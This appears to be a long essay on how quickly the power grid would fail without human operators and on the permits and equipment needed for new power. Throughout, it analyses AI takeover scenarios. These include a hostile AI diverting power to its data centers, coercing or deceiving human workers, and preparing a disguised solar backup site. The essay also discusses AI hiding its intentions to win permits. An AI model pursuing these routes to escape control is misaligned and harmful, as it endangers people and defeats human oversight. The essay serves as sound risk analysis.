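These rates give a rough idea of how quickly plants would fail if nobody repaired them. If a breakdown lasts a week on average, a rate of 9.2% means that a plant typically runs for about ten weeks between breakdowns. Without repairs, half of all conventional plants would break down within seven weeks, and half of the coal plants within about a month. Some of these breakdowns would only reduce a plant's output, but the estimate also assumes that operators and fuel are still available.

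### The first day

The most detailed estimates for a grid with no staff come from the column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* Una, an engineer with long experience in power plant control rooms, wrote it to answer a newspaper reader's question about a zombie apocalypse. Coal supplied half of US electricity at the time, far more than it does now, but most of the column's reasoning still applies.

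At a typical coal plant, bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers above the burners. Full bunkers hold enough coal for 8 to 24 hours or more, but if they are low, the plant may start to lose power after two to four hours. Operators must also handle a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una thinks many unattended coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours.

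Gas turbines need less attention. Una worked at a plant where simple turbines ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But most gas plants store little or no fuel, and a pipeline without staff would probably keep its pressure for only one to three days. Some pipeline equipment runs on electricity, so losing a few power plants could cut off gas to others. A nuclear plant might run unattended for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric plant for days or weeks.

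The grid connecting these plants would probably fail before most of them did. Una expects scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and instability across much of the system within 12. After 24 hours, most of the United States and Canada would have no power, apart from a few areas near hydroelectric plants.

Past blackouts make this timetable believable. In August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants went down within a few hours even though their operators were at work. The operators separated part of western New York, with nearly 6 GW of supply, and later used it to restart the rest of the grid. Failures can also have a common cause. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how a winter storm in Texas in February 2021 raised demand while it froze power plants and the equipment that supports them. Operators had to disconnect customers because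 the remaining plants couldn't meet demand.

A grid can also collapse with plenty of generation available. Spain and Portugal lost power around noon on April 28, 2025, after voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another, according to an expert panel's final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. The panel blamed many interacting causes, including poor voltage control. Power Peak Digest reports that sudden losses of more than 2.5 GW from wind and solar plants helped push the voltage too high.

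Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, is hard because most large power plants need electricity to start, as Practical Engineering's *What Is A Black Start Of The Power Grid?* (2022) explains. Engineers begin with plants that can start on their own, such as some hydroelectric plants, and use their power to start others. They reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand balanced. In Spain and Portugal, the first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Some areas waited up to 16 hours for power, which heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* describes as a very good result for a blackout that large. Regular practice helps, and Digital Substation reports that the panel recommends testing black starts at least every three years.

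An AI in a large data center would typically have enough diesel for one to three days, and it would have to do the same job in that time without those crews.

### Weeks, months and years

Una's timetable assumes that the control rooms are empty, but an AI that controlled their computers could do much of the dispatching itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects some of that work to be automated. The AI also wouldn't need to save the whole grid, since all AI chips together can use only 1% to 2% of the world's electricity. It could cut off nearly everyone else and keep a few power plants running for its own data centers.

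Una describes human operators doing something similar in a slower disaster. They would split the grid into islands so that one failed plant didn't bring down others, disconnect whole districts, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Fuel and spare parts would then determine how long the power lasted.

| Source | With nobody at the controls | With working controls but no new fuel or repairs |
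|---|---|---|
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Days, until pipeline pressure falls |
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | About 110 days, if machines can move the coal |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Up to about 500 days |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |
| Solar with batteries | Until a fault or grid failure shuts it down | Years, with a gradual loss of output |

The coal figure comes from the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At the end of September, US plants had enough coal for 111 to 114 days at their usual rate of use, depending on the type of coal. Running at half output would stretch that to more than seven months. Nuclear plants refuel about every 500 days, at different times, so the average reactor would have about 250 days of fuel left. After a reactor shut down, its fuel would still need cooling, which takes electricity.

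Breakdowns would stop many of these plants before the fuel ran out. Hydroelectric plants are the most likely to keep running for a long time because they are simple and rain refills their reservoirs. If they provide even 5% of US electricity, they average 25 GW, roughly half of what the world's AI chips can draw. The AI would still need a working connection from the dam to a data center, which a fallen tree or a failed transformer could break.

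### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the parts that keep them working. People also make the chips, through a supply chain that depends on a few companies in different parts of the world and on knowledge that engineers pass on through apprenticeship. The argument is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

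AI Impacts argues that even if a superintelligent AI worked out how to do all these jobs itself, it couldn't be confident in its skills without testing them. If it attacked before then, it would be risking its own future. Having robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't guarantee those skills, since most people have such hands and still can't repair a turbine or run a chip factory.

This argument is strongest for electricity, because the AI would have only hours or days to correct a mistake. It could take longer to learn to make chips, as long as it kept the power on. An AI might still be willing to take the risk if it expected people to shut it down soon.

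AI Impacts thinks an AI would give itself away by testing these skills in advance. People may find it hard to tell whether an AI is deceiving them about its goals, but they would much more easily notice one running its own power grid or manufacturing its own chips. That is true of a secret project, but if companies automated power plants and chip factories to save money, an AI could practice openly at its owners' expense without alarming anyone.

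AI Impacts says the chips themselves last about five to seven years, much longer than the grid would last without people. Suppose chips fail at random after an average of six years, and the AI starts with about 50 million H100-equivalents, close to the present stock. About 9 million would still work after ten years, and 1.8 million after 20 years, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the chips wore out instead of failing at random, most would stop within the same few years, but the AI could keep some switched off as spares. Some people think chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust.

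A commenter on the post objects that it never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them. An AI could keep some people alive, for example. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needed until it learned their skills, but thinks that winning over so many people in so many countries would be much harder than winning over a small group of its choice.

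In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, describes his team's study of how an AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team concluded that the AI would need the goal of extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, human helpers who kept its actions hidden, and the ability to carry on without people. It would have to carry on without them because survivors would isolate themselves, and finding them would take time after society had begun to collapse.

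Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If it struck at random, only four or five of the 43,700 American power plant operators and dispatchers would survive. An AI that depended on human labor could therefore lose its electricity long before humanity was extinct.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as the milestone at which AI would no longer have this weakness. The term means a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

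To meet the definition, the AIs would first have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that hold their chips. They could make some more copies of themselves through better software, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make new chips and build more power plants. In the long run they would also need to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

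An AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail the test because people had never given it enough robots. Cotra doesn't expect that gap to last long, because AI companies and chip manufacturers would have strong commercial reasons to automate their work. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

Present AI systems are far from self-sufficient. In forecasts summarized in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 2.5% chance that self-sufficient AI would arrive by the end of 2026. In a later post, she points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. The first sign of change would be a sector that could produce anything at all without people, which she calls "adequacy." For AI production, which includes power plants as well as chip factories, she expects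 adequacy to come after AI has taken over most AI research.

### The debate over robots

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. He gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. Cotra and Lee discussed their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026.

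Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. Waymo has working driverless cars but will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee thinks that after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable ones.

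He thinks no such prototype exists yet. Human hands have a good sense of touch and can apply the right amount of force. Human bodies also heal and can work for decades. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't much use, and an AI would need other robots to repair it.

Cotra thinks robots' limited intelligence is a bigger obstacle than their bodies. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and better AI could make them much more useful. The number could also grow quickly. If manufacturers made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 10 million after ten years and 100 million during the fourteenth year, including any that had since broken. Lee agrees that production is fairly predictable once the trend begins, but says reliability is not.

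They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. An AI that learned quickly could also do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

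Cotra's reply is more convincing for chip factories than for the rest of the economy. A shortage of chips gives companies a strong reason to automate chipmaking, but a self-sufficient AI would also need a way to repair remote power lines and clear blocked conveyors in mines. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep people for the rest, because that would be cheaper than building robots that can do everything. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at about the same time. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid the problem by inventing tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological.

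Lee and Cotra both think an AI could run a society with human workers much sooner than with robots. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this might become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggests that the AI might need only thousands of people if it also had millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more because the work is spread around the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to measure the number and track how quickly it falls.

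### A small system on salvaged solar panels

These forecasts are for an AI that keeps a large industrial system running and expands it. Some people think a much smaller system could survive the end of the grid. They imagine that all humans have died and one AI remains, as capable as John von Neumann, running on a solar-powered chip and controlling two robots. The robots collect more solar panels and chips from houses and data centers, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. If one robot breaks, the other repairs it.

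Critics of this idea expect the grid to collapse within days and most generators to stop within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity. But the imagined system uses solar panels, which can last for 30 years, instead of the grid. At least one critic accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. The remaining disagreement is about whether the AI could set up such a system in time and whether so little power would be enough.

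In a place as sunny as Las Vegas, supplying a constant kilowatt through an average day takes about 5 kW of panels and a 17 kWh battery, according to Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025). Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* describes a model for more reliable power, with 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries for each constant gigawatt. In Muscat, Oman, that would meet demand for 99% of the hours in a year, so an AI that could save its work and switch itself off would lose only about 90 hours a year. Both designs could easily be built at a smaller scale.

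| | Constant 1 kW | Constant 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity | 5 to 6 kW | 5 to 6 MW |
| Panels of 400 watts each | 13 to 15 | 12,500 to 15,000 |
| Battery storage | 17 kWh | 17 MWh |
| Electric car batteries of 60 kWh each | Less than a third of one | About 280 |
| What it could run | One gaming graphics card and two light robots | Six GB200 racks and about 100 robots |

The smaller system could fit on the roof of a house. Its graphics card would use 450 watts, leaving 550 watts for the robots and everything else. The human-level mind that Byrnes describes might run on that card, but nobody has found the algorithm for it. Kimi K2.6 would need 5.6 kilowatts, which would take 70 to 84 panels and about 95 kWh of batteries, not counting power for any robots.

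A one-megawatt system would be much more capable. Six racks draw about 810 kilowatts, enough for nearly 240 agents at the 3.4 kilowatts per agent estimated for the Navier–Stokes work. The other 190 kilowatts could run 100 robots at one kilowatt each, with some left for losses and repairs. Moving 15,000 panels would be slow, so the AI would do better to take over an existing solar farm near a data center.

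An AI that wanted to survive a grid collapse would need to prepare its solar site, because many solar installations switch off when the grid fails. The equipment that converts their output to alternating current relies on the grid to set the voltage and frequency. A battery system designed to set them itself solves this problem, and a good electrician could install one using ordinary parts. The AI could have people do this beforehand, and the work would look like a normal backup power project.

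The robots would be harder to obtain. Students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control, but replacing a failed power converter would be much harder. The AI would also have to rely on salvaged chips until it could make new ones. It might eventually draw the circuits with electron beams, which is much slower than the method modern factories use but needs far simpler machines. If any people had survived, a few of them could destroy a small solar-powered site and its robots.

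A small remnant of the AI could probably secure enough electricity for itself well before AI could run a modern economy alone. Its ability to rebuild from there would depend mostly on its robots.

### Keeping people at work

An AI with long-term goals that depends on human labor has a reason to keep the necessary people alive and working, at least until it can replace them. These people would not have to be free or know whom they are working for. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work.

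*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's study from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a similar point about conquest. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million. An AI that gained control by forcing a surrender would keep nearly all of its human workforce, and could take as long as it needed to build replacements.

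The workers would have some power over the AI, because a widespread strike could shut down the grid within a day or so. But a strike would cut off electricity to homes and hospitals too, and the AI could punish the people who organized it. The threat of a strike would also weaken as robots took over more of the work. Cotra worries most about the stage when an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because that many might help willingly or under coercion.

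An AI's dependence on people for electricity offers no protection if the AI doesn't care whether it survives. AI Impacts acknowledges this possibility and compares it to murder-suicide among people. It also argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. But a person could still order such an AI to carry out an attack, and an attack that took three days would need only three days of electricity. An AI that did want to survive might also attack because it overestimated its ability to run the grid, and the power would fail only afterward.

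## Permits and grid connections for new power

An AI that wanted more electricity than it could buy or divert would need new power plants, and new data centers to use their output. If it worked through a lawful American company, the company would need permission to build both and connect them to the grid. A typical new US power plant takes more than five years to get from its first grid application to regular operation, including roughly three years to get a signed connection agreement.

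### Connecting a power plant

To connect a planned 500 MW gas plant, a developer applies to the regional grid operator, pays a deposit and, on many grids, proves it has land to build on. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains the next steps, which are much the same on every major US grid.

Engineers begin with a system impact study. They add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for lines or transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. The developer can accept the cost or drop out, and almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 happened at this point. If the developer stays in, the grid operator works out how to connect the plant physically and quotes a second price. If the developer accepts that too, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts the upgrades, which it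 normally has to finish before the plant can join the grid.

Besides the connection agreement, the developer of a power plant needs land-use permits, agreements with landowners and buyers for the power. A gas plant also needs an air permit.

When an applicant withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for others, because those studies were based on a grid that included the withdrawn applicant's upgrades. In an extreme case, a 242 MW wind project was already running when a repeat study raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million, or from about $140 to $410 per kilowatt. Grid operators have reduced the problem by studying applicants in groups and splitting the cost of large upgrades among them.

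The grid operator PJM studies projects in groups. In its first transition group, the three study phases took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). That adds up to 15 months, not counting the time applicants waited for the first study to start. The group shrank from 306 projects in the first phase to 130 in the third.

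### The length of the queue

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, publishes a yearly count of US requests to connect to the grid. The July 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, lists 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries waiting for a connection. That is about 1.7 times the country's existing generating capacity, but developers will never build most of it. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%. Withdrawal rates are above 40% even after developers sign a connection agreement.

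If the present queue did no better than past ones, about 270 GW would be built. More than a third of the queue is batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any. Gas is growing fastest, with 253 GW in the queue, 86% more than a year earlier.

The median plant waited less than 20 months for its grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. By 2025, the median time from application to commercial operation was more than five years in the regions with data. The median time to a signed agreement was well over three years.

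Grid connection queues showed some signs of improvement in 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the median project withdrawn in the first half of the year had waited 21 months, compared with 35 months in 2025. Developers with unworkable projects are apparently finding out sooner. In a later update, Interconnection.fyi counted 19 projects that had just started operating after a median wait of 4.68 years. That is slightly less than five years, but 19 projects are too few to show a trend.

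Texas connects plants faster than other regions because its grid operator, ERCOT, lets them start before the utility has finished all the upgrades. In return, plants have to reduce their output when the lines are full. Works in Progress notes that other organized US grids offer a similar option, but that 87% of applicants by capacity choose the slower kind of connection. This qualifies them for payments for being available when demand is high. An AI company in a hurry could give up those payments and connect sooner.

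### Connecting a data center

A data center also needs a grid connection, and it waits in a separate queue. Its developer asks the local utility for an amount of power, such as 400 MW. The utility or the grid operator studies whether the grid can supply it, and the developer agrees to pay for some or all of the upgrades. The utility then builds the lines and substation equipment and switches on the supply, often in stages.

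These queues also include many projects that may never be built. In October 2025, requests to connect data centers to ERCOT's grid totaled 143.5 GW, while the highest total demand on that grid had been 85.9 GW.

States have traditionally controlled the connection of large users because they regulate retail electricity sales. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider a larger role in these connections. The proposal, in FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*, covered users above 20 MW and raised the possibility of completing connection studies in 60 days for those willing to cut their demand when the grid was under stress.

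FERC took a narrower approach on June 18, 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. Its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), defines a large user as a site that needs at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69,000 volts. The order cites PJM's forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of the growth. One Ohio utility in PJM's region expects its peak demand to nearly triple by 2032.

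FERC found that studying a large user's request to connect should take no more than 60 to 90 days, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. In some regions it now takes about nine months. FERC also wants large users to commit money in advance, so that other customers don't have to pay for upgrades if a data center never opens. Users willing to limit their demand could get temporary service while the utility builds the upgrades.

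The orders also call for equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect a large user remotely. This would make it easier to cut a dangerous AI off from the grid, although backup generators could keep its chips running.

The grid operators had 60 days to respond and could ask for up to 90 more. They filed their plans on November 16, 151 days after the orders. Patel (2026) counts five sets of proposals in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review. That is four to six times as long as FERC's target for a large user, but the review would also cover the power plants. The new rules are still proposals, and other parties have 30 days to comment.

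The division of authority between FERC and the states can also cause delays. PJM proposed to curtail power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9, partly because it intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

Some grid operators offer a faster route to a grid connection for companies that build their own power supply. The Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, has a 90-day study for large users paired with power plants. MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, has proposed a 120-day study for users above 200 MW with new generation in the same zone (Howland, 2026, *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*). A rich AI company could therefore get through the studies in months, but it would still have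 to build the plant.

### Power lines and nuclear reactors

A long power line usually needs approval from each state it crosses, and a federal environmental review if it crosses federal land. One state can block a line that mainly benefits its neighbors. Congress has given the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission limited power to approve lines that states hold up, but only in corridors designated by the Department of Energy. Before designating a corridor, the department has to study where the grid needs more capacity. In July it published a draft of the latest study, the *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026).

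A law passed in 2023 set a two-year deadline for federal environmental impact statements. The developers of SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for federal permission in 2008 and received final federal approval for their route in 2023, after changing parts of it.

Nuclear plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the commission to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on applications to build and operate new reactors and 12 months for applications to keep existing ones running. Licensing the newest large US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012. The 18 months don't include the time a company spends designing a reactor and preparing the application, which an AI might be able to shorten.

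| Decision | Deadline or target | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grid study for a large data center | 60 to 90 days | About nine months in some regions |
| Grid studies for a new power plant in PJM | One year, under PJM's proposal | 15 months, plus the wait for them to start |
| Federal approval of a long power line | Two years for the environmental statement | 15 years for SunZia |
| License for a large reactor | 18 months | Almost four years for Vogtle |

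The table shows how much faster agencies would have to work than they have in the past to meet these deadlines. It doesn't show that agencies will miss them, because all of the deadlines are newer than the cases beside them.

### Local refusal

Faster federal decisions won't help a developer if local people refuse the project. Opponents often worry about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A town can keep a data center outside its borders, but the developer can try another county.

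State governments can delay more data centers than towns can. Interconnection.fyi reports that the audit Texas began in August stopped data center approvals across the state until officials could complete their reviews.

### The Memphis turbines

A data center with its own power plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centers are considering some form of off-grid supply. When xAI's Colossus data center opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines there and planned to keep them as emergency backup once the utility upgraded the connection.

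Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before construction starts on a large new source of pollution, and gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application. More than 30 turbines supplied xAI's Colossus site for over a year, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. *Despite Protests, Elon Musk Secures Air Permit for xAI* reports that the county health department granted xAI an air permit for the site in July 2025 despite widespread local opposition. Opponents are challenging that permit.

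xAI then did much the same thing for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. This time it put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. A complaint by the NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

Early in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines of this kind need permits. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, published thermal drone footage showing the Southaven turbines running nearly two weeks after the ruling. Mississippi regulators then issued a permit for 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. E&E News reports that about 20 were powering Colossus 2 by then.

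The NAACP sued on April 14, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). In May it asked the judge to shut down the turbines until they had permits and pollution controls. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* claims that xAI had by then added more turbines without permits.

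The two sides disagree about whether the turbines are "mobile" sources of pollution, which would exempt them from the permit rules for stationary power plants. The NAACP argues that they are not, because each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

In June, the US Justice Department sided with xAI and asked to join the case and have it thrown out. Its lawyers argued that shutting down the turbines would harm national security because they power Grok, an AI model that the Pentagon says it depends on, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it couldn't end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026).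 The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

On October 30 Judge Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

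So far, building first has worked well for xAI. Installing the 27 turbines took five months, and another ten months passed before the judge let the lawsuit go ahead. Colossus 2 is now the largest operating AI data center in the world.

The possible fines are also small for a project this size. At $124,400 a day, a full year of violations would cost $45 million, less than one day's rent for a gigawatt of GB200 chips. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would be $3.4 million a day, about 7% of that rent. A court order to shut down the turbines would threaten the company much more than the fines would.

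Other companies may not be able to copy xAI, because it had turbines available, a state willing to grant a permit while some of them were already running, and a federal government that wanted the data center to stay open. xAI also did this in public. An AI couldn't secretly install dozens of turbines near a city, because neighbors would notice them and anyone with a thermal camera could see whether they were running.

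### Which AI the rules would slow down

Permits and connection queues would delay an AI that worked through a law-abiding company and wanted to look like an ordinary business. The delay would probably be shorter than the five years a typical plant takes, because much of the approval process is reading, modeling and writing, which AI can do quickly. Grid operators are already adopting AI software to speed up their studies, according to the American Public Power Association. A superintelligent AI could also find sites with spare grid capacity, prepare applications without mistakes and predict which upgrades the engineers would ask for.

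Better applications wouldn't remove the whole delay. A typical plant takes a little over three years to reach a connection agreement, then about two more to start operating. Much of those two years goes to construction, which would still be needed even if the studies were instant. The law also fixes some periods, such as the time for public comment. And if every developer used AI to write applications, the number of speculative projects in the queues might grow even further.

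An AI could also persuade officials to make exceptions, perhaps without deceiving them about its usefulness. The Justice Department defended the Southaven turbines because the military relied on the AI they powered, and a harmful AI that had made itself essential to the military could benefit from the same argument. Winning over local voters might be harder, but a developer needs only one suitable town to agree.

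If the AI controlled a national government, it could waive the permits and order the grid operator to connect its data centers, but it would still have to wait for equipment and construction. An AI that was hiding from the government could ignore the permit rules at a small site, but a large site would need fuel deliveries or a pipeline, and inspectors could find it from the air. Legal limits are therefore weakest against an AI that already has political power or needs little new electricity.

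### Competition between jurisdictions

A company that can't get permission in one place can also build somewhere else. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, accepts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that regulation would slow the spread of robots and automated factories, but argues that stopping it would be very hard because companies could build them almost anywhere and make enormous profits.

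If one US state banned the robots, a neighboring state could allow them and take the business. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. Binder writes that someone would allow the robots, and the temptation would never go away, since a country that did so could become vastly richer within a few years.

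The same reasoning applies to power plants and data centers. The Memphis case partly supports it, since Colossus 2 is in Tennessee but gets power from turbines in Mississippi. But Texas halted approvals even though it has unusually fast grid connections and a large data center industry. Governments don't always compete to have the weakest rules, especially when residents bear the burdens and people elsewhere get most of the benefits.

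The best reply to Binder is that a permissive country also needs AI chips, and only a handful of companies make the advanced processors and memory for them. If the governments with power over those companies agreed to restrict exports, a country with cheap electricity and no permit rules would have very few chips to power, and those governments wouldn't have to police every power plant in the world.

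Such an agreement would be difficult to maintain, because China makes some AI chips of its own, smugglers could move others, and new manufacturers would eventually appear. Binder's argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban, but much weaker against a delay of several years, which could be long enough for people to discover that an AI was dangerous.

Binder also assumes that the country hosting the automated industry would keep the benefits. No government would want to host an AI if it expected the AI to overthrow it, however large the profits. But a harmful AI would hide its intentions, and could offer investment and cheap goods through a company that seemed trustworthy. The host government would have a reason to refuse only if it learned of the AI's aims before approving the project.

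## How long plants, lines and equipment take to build

Even with every permit granted, builders need turbines, transformers and cables, and manufacturers have promised much of their output to other customers for years ahead. A new order has to wait in a queue before the factory starts on it, and the equipment then takes more time to make and install. A buyer with enough money or political power can sometimes take another customer's place in the queue, but that doesn't shorten the time needed for manufacturing and installation.

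### Gas turbines

GE Vernova (2026), an American manufacturer, told investors in July that it had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract, including 63 GW of reserved factory slots that customers had not yet turned into orders. Its factories had just reached 20 GW a year and would need nearly six years at that rate to fill the contracts. The company plans to make 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, but it expects that by the end of 2026 it will be mostly sold out through 2030.

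The other two large manufacturers, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, also have large order books, of 69 GW and 32 to 35 GW respectively (Jaffe 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). Siemens Energy will deliver 15 to 16 GW this year, so its order book holds more than four years of work at that rate. But a new customer waits only about three years, probably because the company is adding capacity and some existing customers want their turbines later.

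In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues (2025) write that crews can build a gas plant in as little as a year once the turbine arrives. But they warned that a developer who ordered a turbine in March 2025 was unlikely to have a working plant before 2030, with most of the delay spent in the queue for turbines.

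About 80% of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract, or about 93 GW, is for traditional customers such as utilities, and 20% is for data centers. The traditional customers' 93 GW is well above the 45 to 60 GW that all the world's AI chips can draw. An AI company could pay some of those customers to give up their slots, or a government could reassign them. Either way, the AI company would get its power years earlier and someone else would wait, with no increase in the number of turbines built. Something similar is already happening through ordinary sales. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said demand from US data centers had led many other buyers to postpone their decisions.

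Manufacturers could also expand faster than they plan to. The three companies' order books add up to nearly 220 GW, about as much gas capacity as the United States alone installed from 2001 to 2005. That boom ended abruptly and left turbine makers with factories they didn't need, so they now want firm orders before they expand. Jaffe cites an analyst who thinks GE Vernova's expansion from 20 to 30 GW a year will depend on such orders. A rich buyer could remove the uncertainty about demand by paying in advance, but manufacturers would still need time to get new machine tools and train workers.

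Manufacturers can increase turbine output somewhat without building new factories. GE Vernova (2025) described a way to get another 2 GW from its existing plant in Belfort, France, by making an older 90 MW model. The older turbines burn more fuel for each kilowatt-hour, but GE Vernova has built more than 1,000 of them and sells them as a stopgap for customers who can't wait. Demand for turbines may have eased slightly by late 2026. The company's orders for all products rose 96% in the third quarter, to $29.3 billion, according to the German news report *GE Vernova* (2026). But its turbine orders were slower, according to the title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

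### Engines, fuel cells and on-site generation

Data center developers who can't get a large turbine have turned to smaller machines. Reciprocating engines use pistons, like a car engine, and the largest produce around 20 MW each. Several companies make them, including firms that supply ships. In late 2025, buyers typically waited one to two years. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the best-known American maker, promised the cloud company Oracle a working system within 90 days in 2025 and delivered it in 55. But Bloom planned to expand its factories to only 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output.

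Most of these machines go to on-site generation, mainly because it is faster than waiting for a grid connection. CSIS reports that new data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, can wait up to seven years for electricity. On-site power costs more because small machines are less efficient and a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. The generators xAI rented in Memphis cost far more per unit of electricity than a large plant on the grid.

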